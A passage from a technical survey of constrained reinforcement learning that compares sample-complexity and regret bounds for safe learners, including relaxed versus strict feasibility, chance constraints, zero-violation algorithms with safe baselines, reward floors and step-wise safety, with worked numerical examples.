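Learning to accuracy ε takes about SAH³/ε² episodes. With Δ in place of ε, this becomes

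SAH³/Δ² = SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²).

For the 20-state task, with 4 actions, 10 steps and ε = 0.5, the numbers are as follows, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Target | Tightening Δ | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Relaxed | none | 320,000 |
| Strict, ζ = 5 | 0.25 | 1.28 million |
| Strict, ζ = 1 | 0.05 | 32 million |
| Strict, ζ = 0.1 | 0.005 | 3.2 billion |

If each step took a second, 320,000 episodes would take 37 days, 32 million would take ten years, and 3.2 billion would take about a thousand years.

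Like the unconstrained numbers, these are worst-case scalings, not forecasts. In the proof by Vaswani and colleagues, the constants omitted from the strict rate multiply to more than 10 million, compared with about 4,600 for the relaxed rate. But an ordinary task may be far easier than the worst case.

One reason is that tightening the limit by Δ usually reduces reward by less than HΔ/ζ. The actual loss is about λ*Δ, where λ* is the value at which the algorithm's Lagrange multiplier settles. In the two-policy example, λ* is 1.5 and H/ζ is 10, so lowering the limit by 0.05 reduces reward by 0.075 instead of 0.5. If the optimal safe policy's cost is strictly below the limit, λ* is zero and a small tightening loses nothing. The algorithm doesn't benefit from this because it uses ζ to set Δ before λ* is known.

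The relaxed rate doesn't depend on ζ because the algorithm loosens the limit. The optimal safe policy then satisfies the loosened limit even if the learner slightly overestimates that policy's cost, so the learner doesn't have to give up any reward. The loosening also guarantees some slack in the constraint when ζ is close to zero.

An operator who cannot run enough episodes for the strict rate can use a relaxed learner with a lower limit. If the true limit is 2, the operator can set it to 1.5 and allow a violation of 0.5. After about 320,000 episodes, the delivered policy will have an expected cost of at most 2, provided that some policy has an expected cost of 1.5 or less. But its reward will be within 0.5 of the best policy for a limit of 1.5, not for the true limit. In the two-policy example, the best policy earns 2.75 under the lower limit and 3.5 under the true one. The operator needs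 the strict rate only if this loss is unacceptable and the policy must be certain to meet the true limit while earning close to the best reward possible under it.

The number of samples needed to estimate ζ supports this reading. The algorithm needs ζ as an input, and Vaswani and colleagues show that about SA/((1 − γ)³ζ²) additional samples are enough to estimate it to within a factor of 2. Comparable accuracy is also enough to find some policy that satisfies the limit. For the 20-state task at ζ = 0.1, the corresponding number is 8 million episodes, 1/400 of what the strict target requires.

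### A problem where small errors in cost matter

The tightening argument shows only that one method needs this many samples. Vaswani and colleagues show that every method does by constructing a family of problems in which a tiny error about cost leads to a large loss of reward.

They first explain the idea with a choice between two actions. The first earns H but exceeds the cost limit by ζ, and the second earns nothing but stays below the limit by ζ. The best safe policy takes each action half the time and earns H/2. Now suppose the learner overestimates the second action's cost by a small amount e but estimates everything else exactly. To satisfy the limit according to its estimates, it has to take the second action with probability ζ/(2ζ − e), which is about 1/2 + e/(4ζ). It therefore earns about He/(4ζ) less than the best safe policy.

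With H = 10 and ζ = 0.1, overestimating the cost by 0.02 raises the probability of the worthless action from 50% to about 56% and reduces the reward from 5 to about 4.4. At ζ = 1, the same error would reduce the reward by only about 0.05. If the learner instead underestimates the cost by 0.02, it delivers a policy that breaks the limit.

The full construction hides this difficulty among SA candidate actions. A sequence of branching choices leads from the start to one of S + 1 gates. At each gate, the learner can either take an exit that gives no reward but satisfies the constraint with ζ to spare, or enter a room that gives a reward of 1 per step but violates the constraint by about ζ. In the room, each action keeps the learner there for another step with some probability, and the longer it stays, the smaller the violation.

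One room has a single action, which is slightly better than all the ordinary ones. This room is the best choice in one version of the problem, but in each of SA other versions, one of the ordinary actions is slightly better still. The difference in reward between the rooms is only about εζ(1 − γ), so an unconstrained learner could ignore it. But a constrained learner may enter a room more often if that room misses the constraint by less, and this changes the reward it can earn by about ε. The learner therefore has to test each of the SA actions for a difference of about εζ(1 − γ), which takes 1/((1 − γ)⁵ζ²ε²) samples per action.

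The lower bound applies to any algorithm, but only for the worst problem with a given ζ. In this construction, a policy can compensate for the rewarding rooms only by taking an exit that gives no reward, and a good policy has to do so in a substantial share of its runs. A delivery robot whose safest route is only a little slower than its fastest one doesn't face this difficulty, even if ζ is small. ζ alone is therefore a poor guide to a particular task's difficulty, which also depends on how much reward the learner gives up for each unit of cost it avoids.

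### The same rates without a simulator

Liu and colleagues (2026) prove that a learner without a simulator can achieve the same rates as in the table. For episodes of H steps with step-dependent dynamics, their algorithm needs about SAH³/ε² episodes under relaxed feasibility and SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) under strict feasibility. The relaxed rate matches the lower bound for unconstrained learning.

For strict feasibility, they convert the lower bound of Vaswani and colleagues to episodes. The bound also holds online, because a simulator can generate the episodes that an online algorithm needs, so an online algorithm that beat the bound would also beat it with a simulator.

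Existing methods for unconstrained learning did not carry over directly. Some of their proofs rely on the optimal policy also being optimal from every later step onwards. This fails under a constraint, because a policy may have to give up reward late in an episode to offset costs it incurred early. Other proofs work backwards from the last step, so that the plan for later steps doesn't depend on the estimated transitions at the current step. A limit on total cost breaks this independence because it applies to all the steps together. Replacing the limit with a penalty proportional to cost restores the independence, because the learner can again plan backwards for any fixed penalty rate.

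In each episode, the learner solves the Lagrangian problem in its current model and runs the resulting mixture of policies. It updates the model only when the number of visits to some state-action pair at a given step has doubled. After the last episode, it delivers a mixture of all the policies it has run.

The proof assumes that the learner knows the rewards and costs, although Liu and colleagues say it extends easily to unknown ones. The strict version needs ζ as an input. In discussing earlier work, they describe the method as building on a known safe policy with a known cost, but neither the algorithm's inputs nor the theorems include such a policy. Without one, a learner cannot be sure that its first training episode is safe.

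In fact, the algorithm is optimistic about cost. It subtracts a bonus from the estimated cost of unfamiliar actions, which makes them look safer than the data suggest. To compensate under strict feasibility, it lowers the limit by Δ in every episode. Liu and colleagues bound the violation summed over all episodes, so later episodes below the limit can offset earlier ones above it. Leaving out the error from the repeated price adjustments, which can be made small by more computation, their bound on this sum after K episodes is of order

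√(SAH³K) − KΔ.

Early in training the first term dominates. In the 20-state task with ζ = 1 and Δ = 0.05, the bound rises to 400,000 units of excess cost after 8 million episodes and falls to zero only after 32 million. If the limit is 2, the bound allows each of the first 1,200 episodes to have the maximum cost of 10. The actual violation may be much smaller, but the theorem doesn't guarantee the safety of anyone near the robot during those episodes. Guaranteeing zero violation in every training episode requires different algorithms and a known safe policy.

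The delivered mixture may also include policies from the early episodes. As with any mixture, "zero violation" holds only on average over the random draw, so a single drawn policy can exceed the limit.

### Long-run averages and several constraints

Some systems run continuously, and their operators care about the average reward and cost per step. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (Wei, Li and Yang, 2025) studies this case with a simulator, using the same method. Strict feasibility again takes more samples, about SAM/(ε²ζ²) compared with about SAM/ε² for relaxed feasibility.

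M replaces the episode length and is the sum of the bias span and the transient time. The bias span measures how much the starting state affects total reward or cost in the long run. For example, a robot that needs 50 steps to reach its workbench and then receives a reward of 1 per step collects 50 less reward in total than if it had started there, but its long-run average is the same. The transient time is the expected number of steps before the system reaches states it will keep returning to.

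The factor of 1/ζ² is the same penalty as before, with ζ measured per step instead of per episode. A Slater constant of 1 over a ten-step episode corresponds to 0.1 per step, and both versions give a factor of 100.

The upper bounds depend on strong assumptions. They assume that the learner knows upper bounds on the bias span and transient time and, for the strict target, a lower bound on ζ. They also assume that every deterministic policy satisfies a condition on how much its discounted value varies. The part of the strict lower bound that depends on the bias span holds for any algorithm. However, Wei and colleagues prove the part that depends on the transient time only for algorithms that sample every state and action equally often, so an algorithm that chooses its samples adaptively might beat that part of the bound.

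Mixtures are also more troubling in a system that never resets, because the delivered mixture draws one policy at the start and follows it forever. Suppose the cost limit is 0.2 per step, and the mixture draws a policy with cost 0.5 with probability 1/4 and one with cost 0.1 otherwise. If many machines each draw a policy this way, their average cost is 0.2, but about a quarter of them will run at two and a half times the limit for as long as they operate.

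Adding more constraints has little direct effect on the number of samples needed, because the same transitions can be used to estimate every cost. Vaswani and colleagues note that for relaxed feasibility with m constraints, learning all the rewards and costs as well adds only a factor of log(m + 1). The tightening argument still works if a single policy satisfies every constraint by a margin of ζ.

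But this common ζ can be much smaller than the slack in each constraint alone. Suppose one policy has costs of 0 and 4 on two constraints, another has costs of 4 and 0, and both limits are 2. Each constraint alone has a slack of 2. If these policies and their mixtures are the only ones available, only an equal mixture satisfies both constraints. That mixture has no slack, so ζ is zero and the strict bound is infinite.

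### Limits on the probability of a costly run

A chance constraint requires the total cost of a run to stay below a threshold d with probability at least 1 − p. The policy in the earlier example, which has a cost of 10 in one run out of five and zero otherwise, meets an expected-cost limit of 2 but violates a chance constraint with d = 2 and p = 5%.

Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, prove upper and lower bounds for such problems with a simulator. Apart from logarithms and a factor for the number of possible next states, which they assume to be small, the learner needs about

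SA[1/((1 − γ)³ε²) + 1/((1 − γ)ρ²)]

samples. Here ρ is a margin on the probability. The delivered policy must truly satisfy the chance constraint, and its reward must be within ε of the best policy whose probability of exceeding the threshold is at most p − ρ.

The algorithm tracks the remaining cost budget and computes the highest probability of overspending consistent with the data for every state and remaining budget. Tracking the budget adds many combinations of state and budget but doesn't require more data, because the learner knows the costs and can reuse the same sampled transitions at every budget level. If no policy passes the test, the algorithm reports that the problem is unresolved instead of delivering a policy. Finding the best policy that passes may be very hard computationally. Lu and Yi assume a planner that can do it, so their bounds concern only the amount of data.

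With 20 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.5, the reward term is 320,000 samples. The safety term is also 320,000 at ρ = 0.05, but rises to 8 million at ρ = 0.01. The safety term doesn't depend on ε, and the lower bound holds for any ε up to a fixed fraction of the largest possible reward. Within that range, accepting a much less accurate reward doesn't reduce the number of samples needed for safety.

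The two terms add up, whereas ε and ζ multiply in the strict rate for expected costs. Much of this difference comes from the comparison policy, so it doesn't necessarily mean that chance constraints are easier to satisfy exactly. Lu and Yi compare the learner only with policies that have a margin, so the reward lost by requiring a margin doesn't count. The same choice would make the terms add up for expected costs too. A strict learner compared with the best policy for a limit of b − Δ would need about SAH³(1/ε² + 1/Δ²) episodes. Lu and Yi say that their safety term is not directly comparable with the strict bounds because the margins differ.

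For expected costs, tightening the limit loses at most HΔ/ζ in reward, because policies can be mixed. Lu and Yi's bounds are for deterministic policies, which cannot be mixed this way, so a small margin can lose a great deal of reward. Suppose p is 5% and there are only two policies, one that earns 8 and exceeds the threshold in 4.5% of runs, and another that earns 2 and never exceeds it. With ρ = 0.01, the guarantee compares the learner only with the second policy, so a learner can meet it by delivering that policy, which earns a quarter of the optimal safe policy's reward. Reducing ρ to 0.005 adds the first policy to the comparison but raises the safety term to 32 million samples.

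## Regret bounds for learners that must be safe on average in every episode

The online algorithm in the previous section may exceed the cost limit in many training episodes. A zero-violation guarantee instead requires that, with high probability, every policy the learner runs has an expected cost of at most b. The algorithms that provide this guarantee are given a safe baseline policy to start from.

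The algorithm in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) can't be safe in every episode, but it guarantees that the share of episodes exceeding the limit by more than a fixed amount shrinks to zero as training continues. Earlier algorithms that adjust a penalty on cost can be unsafe in half of all episodes even when the average over their policies is safe.

### How a safe baseline makes exploration possible

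Suppose the baseline's expected cost is b − κ, and the learner wants to try a policy whose expected cost might be as high as C. As in the mixtures described earlier, it can run that policy with probability w and the baseline otherwise. The expected cost stays within b as long as

w ≤ κ/(C − b + κ).

If the cost is 1 for an episode with a collision and 0 otherwise, the expected cost is the probability of a collision. With a limit of 0.2 and a baseline that collides in 10% of episodes, κ is 0.1. The learner may then run even a policy that is certain to collide (C = 1) in one episode out of nine.

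Early in training, C may be as high as H, but w can still be at least κ/H. The learner can therefore try every policy some of the time, which lets it correct an overly pessimistic estimate of that policy's cost.

S-OPS, an algorithm from *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2024), uses this rule directly. As Zuo and Stradi (2026) explain in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, S-OPS looks in each episode for a policy that has high reward and would satisfy the limit if the uncertain costs turned out low. It then computes C for this policy and chooses randomly between the policy and the baseline, using the weight above.

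OptPess-LP, which Liu and colleagues published in 2021, explores without such a draw. It runs only the baseline until the pessimistic estimate of the baseline's cost is below the midpoint between its true cost and the limit (1.5 if the true cost is 1 and the limit is 2). From then on, other policies also have pessimistic cost estimates within the limit, and the algorithm runs the one with the highest optimistic reward estimate. These policies can randomise at each step, and for any mixture of two policies, one of them visits each state and action as often as the mixture does. The search therefore includes policies that explore a little and otherwise behave like the baseline.

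### What a limit on the average permits

The earlier objection to mixtures applies here too, because this kind of safety holds only in expectation. Suppose the learner in the collision example runs 9,000 episodes with the weights above. It uses the baseline in 8,000 episodes, with about 800 collisions, and the exploratory policy in the other 1,000, all of which end in a collision. The total of about 1,800 collisions is 20% of episodes, so the learner satisfies the constraint. But it causes twice as many collisions as the baseline would alone, and more than half of them come from the exploratory policy.

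Forbidding the random draw between policies would not help, because an equivalent policy that randomises at each step has the same expected cost. The constraint is weak because it treats one certain collision the same as ten episodes with a 10% risk each. This may be reasonable if the cost is money, energy or wear. For a rare disaster, the operator would need a much lower limit, which would slow exploration. With a limit of 0.001 and a baseline risk of 0.0005, the learner could run the doubtful policy only once in about 2,000 episodes.

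Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* for limits on whole episodes, because step-wise limits can be too cautious. Their example is a drone, which may use a lot of energy for a moment as long as it doesn't drain its battery. But a limit on expected energy use doesn't prevent the drone from draining its battery on a particular flight.

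### What zero violation costs in regret

A cost limit reduces reward during learning because the learner has to mix the policy it would otherwise run with a safe baseline. Suppose the optimal safe policy has expected cost exactly b, and the learner's upper bound on that cost is C = b + e. If the baseline's expected cost is κ below b, the learner can give the optimal policy a weight of κ/(κ + e). The baseline gets the rest, which is at most e/κ, and may earn up to H less per episode, so the loss is at most He/κ per episode. The error e shrinks roughly like 1/√k after k episodes, so the losses over K episodes add up to order √K/κ.

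This is the same division by a margin as in the tightening argument for delivered policies. OptPess-LP doesn't compute the mixture, and its proof requires only that such a mixture pass the safety test. The policy the algorithm selects must then have an estimated reward at least as high as the mixture's. This argument works only if the algorithm adds a large bonus to its reward estimates. In the 20-state task with κ = 1, it adds 8,241β to the estimated reward of each step, 41 times what it adds to the cost.

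OptPess-LP, DOPE (2022) and DOPE+ (2024) all have zero violation, and each has a lower regret bound than the one before. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Yu, Lee and colleagues, introduced DOPE+. The table gives the regret bounds for long runs, without constants and logarithms, and compares them with the unconstrained rate for 20 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and κ = 1.

| Algorithm | Regret | Multiple of the unconstrained rate |
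|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | √(H³SAK) | 1 |
| OptPess-LP | √(H⁶S³AK)/κ | 632 |
| DOPE | √(H⁶S²AK)/κ | 141 |
| DOPE+ | √(H⁵S²AK)/κ | 45 |

Average regret falls in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of episodes, so a regret bound 45 times as large means about 2,000 times as many episodes to reach the same average. OptPess-LP needs 400,000 times as many.

Both improvements come from a smaller allowance for errors in the estimated transitions. OptPess-LP allows the same error β for each of the S possible next states, so its allowance grows with S. DOPE uses narrower intervals for improbable next states. Since the probabilities sum to 1, the interval widths sum to about √S × β instead of S × β.

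DOPE treats each step as if the reward or cost still to come could vary by the full H. Yu and colleagues show that this can't happen at every step. A total between 0 and H has a variance of at most H²/4 over the whole episode, and this limit applies to all the steps combined. The allowance in DOPE+ therefore has a coefficient of 8√H where DOPE has 2H, plus some other terms. The new coefficient is smaller only when episodes are longer than 16 steps. For ten steps, it is about 25, compared with 20 for DOPE. The table leaves out constants and so overstates the advantage of DOPE+ for a task as short as this one. Yu and colleagues also fixed a small gap in the analysis of DOPE, which assumes that the allowance never grows as data accumulate.

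The bounds also contain terms that don't grow with K but can be very large. When κ is at most 1, OptPess-LP has an extra term of H⁵S³A/κ², which is 3.2 billion in the 20-state task at κ = 1. No learner can lose more than 10 per episode, so the bound guarantees nothing for the first 320 million episodes. DOPE+ has an extra term of the same order, according to Zuo and Stradi.

### Too many states to count

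All these bounds grow with the number of states, as does the time needed to solve the linear programmes. Kitamura and colleagues replace the states with d known features of each state and action, and assume that transition probabilities, rewards and costs are linear in these features. Their algorithm has zero violation and regret of order √(d⁵H⁸K)/κ, plus a term of order 1/κ². Neither term depends on the number of states.

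In each episode, the algorithm searches for a suitable weight λ on safety:

1. For a given λ, it works backwards from the last step and makes each action more likely the higher its optimistic reward plus λ times its pessimistic safety value.
2. If the policy for λ = 0 passes the pessimistic safety test, it runs that policy.
3. If even the policy for the largest allowed λ fails the test, it runs the baseline.
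4. Otherwise, it repeatedly halves the range of λ and runs a policy that passes the test with λ close to the smallest value that works.

Kitamura and colleagues prove that the algorithm uses the baseline in at most about d³H⁴/κ² episodes, up to a logarithmic factor. It runs in polynomial time with zero violation, a large improvement over the previous best method for this setting, which allowed violations of order √K and needed computing time of order K^H.

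This bound is worse than DOPE+'s when there are few states, because it has higher powers of d and H. With five features, ten steps and four actions, its leading term is lower than DOPE+'s only if the task has more than about 900 states. The assumption of exact linearity is also strong, because an error in the features could make a pessimistic cost estimate too low.

### Which factors have a matching lower bound

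Yu and colleagues point out that the regret lower bound of √(H³SAK) for unconstrained learning also holds under a constraint, because the cost might be zero everywhere. If κ is proportional to H, the regret bound of DOPE+ is larger than this lower bound by only a factor of √S.

The factor of √S probably comes from the proofs. Regret bounds for unconstrained learning once had it too, until researchers removed it by comparing the learner's policy with a fixed policy that doesn't depend on the data, usually the optimal one. Li and colleagues, who designed StepMix, explain that this is harder for a cautious learner because the safety test can keep its policy far from the optimal one early in training, which makes the comparison too loose to be useful. They solved this problem for constraints on reward.

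The factor of 1/κ is more important when the margin is small. Kitamura and colleagues list seven earlier safe algorithms whose regret, like that of their own, is of order √K/κ, and write that whether this can be reduced to √K "remains open". Zuo and Stradi's results from October 2026 go most of the way to an answer. They study a harder problem, in which rewards may change arbitrarily between episodes and the learner competes with the best single safe policy in hindsight. They prove that regret must be at least of order

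√K/ζ + 1/(κζ),

and give an algorithm that matches this in K, κ and ζ, apart from logarithms. The Slater constant ζ can be much larger than the baseline's margin κ.

A small example shows why the 1/ζ factor in regret is unavoidable. Each episode has one step. A good action earns a reward of 1, and its expected cost is either exactly the limit or 1/√K above it. A safe action earns 0, and its expected cost is ζ below the limit. Costs are noisy, so K episodes aren't enough to distinguish the two cases reliably. To be safe in both cases, the learner must take the safe action with a probability of about 1/(ζ√K). If the good action was in fact within the limit, the learner loses about √K/ζ in total reward. With a million episodes and ζ = 0.1, the learner can't rule out an excess of 0.001, so it must take the safe action about 1% of the time, and in that case it loses about 10,000.

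This example doesn't depend on rewards changing, so the factor 1/ζ seems unavoidable for fixed rewards too. The lower bound for strict feasibility in the previous section supports this. A learner with zero violation can output a mixture of its past policies, which is strictly feasible, so its average regret can't fall faster than that bound allows. For episodes of H steps, this implies worst-case regret of at least √(H⁵SAK)/ζ if knowing the baseline doesn't help. It shouldn't help in the construction behind that bound, because the safe exit is the same in every version of the problem. DOPE+ would then be within a factor of √S of the best possible rate whenever the baseline has the largest possible margin.

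When the baseline's margin is smaller than ζ, a learner can improve on the √K/κ regret bound. Zuo and Stradi's algorithm, MA-OPS, first searches for a better baseline. It repeatedly picks the policy with the largest optimistic estimate of the margin and, to stay safe, tests it in a mixture with the supplied baseline. The search stops when the pessimistic estimate of a policy's margin is at least half the optimistic estimate of ζ. S-OPS then runs with that policy as its baseline.

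The search needs only a rough estimate, so it takes on the order of 1/ζ² exploratory episodes. Each requires about ζ/κ baseline episodes, for a total on the order of 1/(κζ). Suppose the limit in the 20-state task is 2, the supplied baseline has an expected cost of 1.9, and some other policy has an expected cost of 0. Then κ is 0.1 and ζ is 2, so replacing κ with ζ reduces the leading term by a factor of 20. But the bound on the search also depends on the number of states and steps, and comes to about 80 million episodes even ignoring constants. The regret bound for MA-OPS is optimal only in K, κ and ζ, and nobody has yet shown how much of its dependence on other quantities is necessary.

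The same paper gives another example of an algorithm with a better regret bound than its original analysis proved. The original analysis of S-OPS gave a bound of order √K/κ² for margins below 1. Zuo and Stradi improved the bound to √K/κ without changing how S-OPS chooses its policies. Their proof uses the fact that the learner rarely runs a policy while its cost is very uncertain.

### Several objectives, or no baseline

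*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) extends the zero-violation guarantee to problems with several objectives, such as making a robot move quickly and smoothly while using little energy. Its algorithm, CSTRL, searches for a safe policy that no other safe policy can beat on one objective without doing worse on another. Learning without the constraint and then discarding unsafe policies could leave no policy at all. If an unsafe policy scores 5 on both objectives and the best safe one scores 4 on both, an unconstrained learner would keep only the unsafe policy, which would then be discarded.

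After T episodes, CSTRL returns a policy within order 1/√T of the optimum for a given preference among the objectives. This is the usual rate in T. The guarantee also covers limits on the expected cost at a single step, which are weaker than limits that must hold with certainty at each step.

CSTRL needs to know a safe baseline and its costs, but the paper also relaxes this requirement. If the learner knows the baseline but not its costs, it can estimate them and still avoid all violations. If it knows neither, the total violation is bounded by a constant independent of T.

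Such constants can be large. Liu and colleagues proved a similar result in 2021 for OptPess-PrimalDual, which takes as input the cost of a safe policy but not the policy itself. For the 20-state task and a margin of 1, their bound on the total violation is above 3 billion. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* gives a bound on the time a learner needs to find its own baseline, which grows like 1/ζ⁴. At ζ = 1 and 95% confidence, the explicit terms alone give about 9 billion ten-step episodes. These are upper bounds, and a real learner may need far less, but they show how much a supplied baseline contributes to the guarantees.

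### Does safety add nearly nothing to reward-free exploration?

A variant of CSTRL explores before it knows the operator's preference. Reward-free exploration goes further and collects data without any reward, so that the learner can later compute a near-optimal policy for whatever reward it is given. Huang, Yang and Liang (2022) state their conclusion in their title, *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL*. This is surprising because the learner needs a good model of all the states and actions that might matter, which seems to conflict with a limit on where it may go.

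Their method, SWEET, scales total reward and cost per episode to lie between 0 and 1. It uses an error function U, which bounds how far the estimated model can be wrong about any policy's value. Exploration in the version for finite problems works as follows:

1. The learner runs the baseline for the first episode and estimates the transitions.
2. It adds U to the baseline's estimated cost. If the sum is above the limit minus κ/2, it runs the baseline again.
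3. Otherwise, it considers every policy whose estimated cost plus U is within the limit, and runs the one with the largest U, about which it knows least.
4. It stops when even this largest U is below a threshold.

When the learner receives the reward and a possibly different cost limit, it computes the best policy for its model, again adding U to the estimated cost.

The learner never runs a policy that fails the safety test, but it can learn about one by running a policy that behaves like a mixture of that policy and the baseline. Huang and colleagues choose U so that the uncertainty of a mixture is at least the weighted average of its parts' uncertainties. If the mixture's uncertainty is small, the uncertainty of the policy that wasn't run must also be small, although larger by a factor that depends on the margin. The learner can therefore learn about the whole task from policies that satisfy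 the limit, and the constraint doesn't cause a permanent loss of reward.

The margins are what the title leaves out. Without any constraint, the method needs about HS²A/ε² episodes, which matches the best earlier result. If exploration must be safe but the later task has no constraint, it needs about

(HS²A/ζ²)(1/ε² + 1/κ²).

Huang and colleagues call 1/ζ² a "blow-up factor". It arises because the stopping threshold is proportional to ζ and the number of episodes grows with the inverse square of the threshold.

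In the collision example, the limit is 0.2 and κ is 0.1. If some policy never collides, ζ is 0.2. With 20 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and ε = 0.1, exploration takes about 1.6 million episodes without a constraint and about 80 million when it must be safe. If the later task also has a cost limit with a Slater constant of 0.2, the bound rises to about a billion episodes, or 650 times the number without a constraint.

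The title is therefore accurate only in the sense that, for fixed margins, the bound grows with S, A, H and 1/ε exactly as it does without a constraint. Huang and colleagues match unconstrained results by setting both margins to 1, the largest possible value, and the cost to zero. The factor due to the later cost limit is the strict-feasibility penalty from the previous section, which no algorithm can avoid in the worst case. The factor of 1/ζ² for safe exploration comes from an upper bound, so a better method might remove it.

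For small ε, κ matters little in this version because its term doesn't depend on ε. It matters more in a second version of SWEET, for large problems whose features the learner doesn't know in advance. In this version, the learner takes random actions at two steps of an episode with probability κ/6, or 1/60 at κ = 0.1. The bound contains 1/(κ²ζ²ε²), so a small baseline margin multiplies the whole requirement. At κ = 0.1 and ζ = 0.2, the factor 1/(κ²ζ²) is 2,500.

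### A floor on reward

Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) began research on reward floors in reinforcement learning with *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*. They applied the floor to the running total of expected reward, which must be at least a fraction 1 − α of the baseline's. Running the baseline therefore builds up slack that the learner can later use to explore.

The condition applies to expected rewards, given the policies the learner has run. Applying it to the rewards the learner actually receives would make it impossible to satisfy, because even the optimal policy can earn low rewards by chance, and allowing for this would require a slack that grows like √t.

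Without resets, the budget is harder to manage than in a bandit problem, where actions don't affect what happens next. A delivery robot that tries a new route may end up far from its depot with a low battery, and switching back to the baseline then doesn't immediately restore the baseline's usual reward. CUCRL2, the algorithm Garcelon and colleagues propose, computes an optimistic policy and then a pessimistic estimate of the total reward if it runs that policy for a while. CUCRL2 runs the policy if the estimate satisfies the condition and runs the baseline otherwise. Garcelon and colleagues assume that every policy eventually reaches every state, which rules out traps.

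*Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues, 2023) extends the approach to continuous problems. Its model-free learner evaluates a new policy on recorded episodes, giving more weight to those that the new policy would have been more likely to produce. This works only if the new policy isn't too different from those already in the record. The episodes in which the learner falls back on the baseline add regret that grows only logarithmically with K.

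For finite problems with resets, Yang and colleagues proved in 2022 that the constraint on total reward leads to regret of at least

√(H³SAK) + H³SAΔ₀/(κ(κ + Δ₀)),

as Li and colleagues report. Δ₀ is the difference between the optimal reward per episode and the baseline's, and the first term is the unconstrained rate. Yang and colleagues also gave an algorithm that matches the bound up to logarithms.

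StepMix has to stay above the floor in every episode, so it can't save up a budget. In each episode, it constructs an optimistic policy and a series of candidates that change step by step from the baseline into that policy. If the optimistic policy isn't certain to stay above the floor, StepMix can run a mixture of two candidates instead. Its regret is of order

√(H³SAK) + H³SAΔ₀/κ².

Suppose the baseline in the 20-state task earns 5, the floor is 4.5 and the optimum is 6, so κ = 0.5 and Δ₀ = 1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the lower bound's added term is about 107,000 and StepMix's is 320,000. The main term is 283,000 at a million episodes and 2.83 million at a hundred million, so the constraint more than doubles StepMix's bound in the shorter run and adds 11% in the longer one.

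A run must also be long enough for learning to beat staying with the baseline, which would lose 1 per episode. Averaged per episode, the unconstrained bound falls below 1 after 80,000 episodes, and StepMix's after about 525,000.

The added term in Li and colleagues' bound is 1 + Δ₀/κ times the lower bound, a ratio they describe as a small constant factor. It is 3 in this example but 51 for a poor baseline with Δ₀ = 5 and κ = 0.1. Since the lower bound is for the weaker constraint on total reward, the gap may be extra regret that a floor on every episode makes unavoidable, or it may come from the proof. Li and colleagues also show that StepMix can extract a baseline from recorded data instead of being given one, if there is enough data and a safe policy generated it.

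### Why one cost is added and the other multiplied

A floor on reward adds a fixed amount to regret, while a limit on a separate cost multiplies the leading term by 1/ζ in the worst case. This is because the optimal policy earns more reward than the floor requires, but its cost may be exactly at the limit.

In the example with a floor of 4.5, the optimal policy earns 6, which exceeds the floor by κ + Δ₀ = 1.5. Once the learner can estimate that policy's value to within 1.5, it can run the policy in every episode without mixing in the baseline. The number of diluted episodes is therefore finite, however long the run, and after that, uncertainty about the policy adds no more regret than it would without a constraint.

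Suppose the constraint is a cost limit of 2, the optimal safe policy costs exactly 2, and κ = 1. If the learner knows this cost to within 0.1, it can give the policy a weight of 1/1.1, or 91%. With an error of 0.01, it can use 99%. No finite amount of data allows 100%, so the learner loses some reward in every episode. The loss in episode k shrinks at the same rate as the error, like 1/√k, so the total over K episodes grows like √K, as fast as the ordinary regret from learning.

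A cost limit should behave like a reward floor if the optimal safe policy stays well below it. Zuo and Stradi cite a 2019 bandit result that gives lower regret when the best action has a known positive margin. But operators usually impose a cost limit because the most rewarding behaviour would exceed it. There is then always an optimal policy exactly at the limit, because mixing a policy below the limit with a more rewarding unsafe one raises both reward and cost until the cost reaches the limit.

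## Regret bounds when every single step must be safe

A limit that applies at every step rules out the mixtures described in the previous section. The learner also has to avoid actions that are harmless in themselves but lead to a state where every further action is harmful.

### Working backwards from the last step

Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, describe the permitted behaviour as a safe subgraph. Imagine every state at every step as a point, with arrows from each action to all the states that may follow it. The safe subgraph keeps only the points and arrows that a safe policy may use. To find it, start at the end of the episode, where every state counts as safe, and apply two rules at each earlier step:

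- An action is safe if its cost is at most the limit τ and every state that may follow it is safe at the next step.
- A state is safe if it has at least one safe action.

Suppose a robot starts at a door near a stairwell, has three steps, and faces a limit of 0.5.

| Step | State | Action | Cost | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Door | slow | 0 | Hall |
| 1 | Door | fast | 0 | Hall (90%) or Ramp (10%) |
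| 2 | Hall | left | 0 | Dock |
| 2 | Hall | right | 0.8 | Dock |
| 2 | Ramp | brake or steer | 0 | Stairs |
| 3 | Dock | wait or charge | 0 | end |
| 3 | Stairs | brake or steer | 1 | end |

At step 3, Stairs is unsafe because both actions there have a cost of 1. At step 2, braking and steering on the ramp have zero cost, but both lead to Stairs, so Ramp is unsafe too. Hall is safe because the robot can go left. At step 1, going fast may lead to Ramp, so only going slowly is safe. The safe subgraph is the path from Door through Hall to Dock.

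A limit of 0.5 on the expected total cost would allow the robot to go fast and then left, which has an expected total cost of 0.1. Under the step-wise limit, even a one-in-a-million chance of reaching the ramp would make going fast unsafe.

Zuo and colleagues tested what happens when a learner skips the backward reasoning. In their five-step task, the more rewarding branch leads to a state where both actions exceed the limit. After detecting this, their learner never entered the branch again. A version that judged each action only by its own cost entered it another 9,910 times on average in 10,000 episodes, and its total violation was 1,994, compared with 12 for their learner.

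The limit in this research usually applies to an action's mean cost, so "safe at every step" can be a weaker guarantee than it sounds. In the experiments by Zuo and colleagues, each cost is 0 or 1 and the limit on the mean is 0.6, so an action can count as safe even if it incurs the cost more than half the time.

### Zero violations from a known safe start

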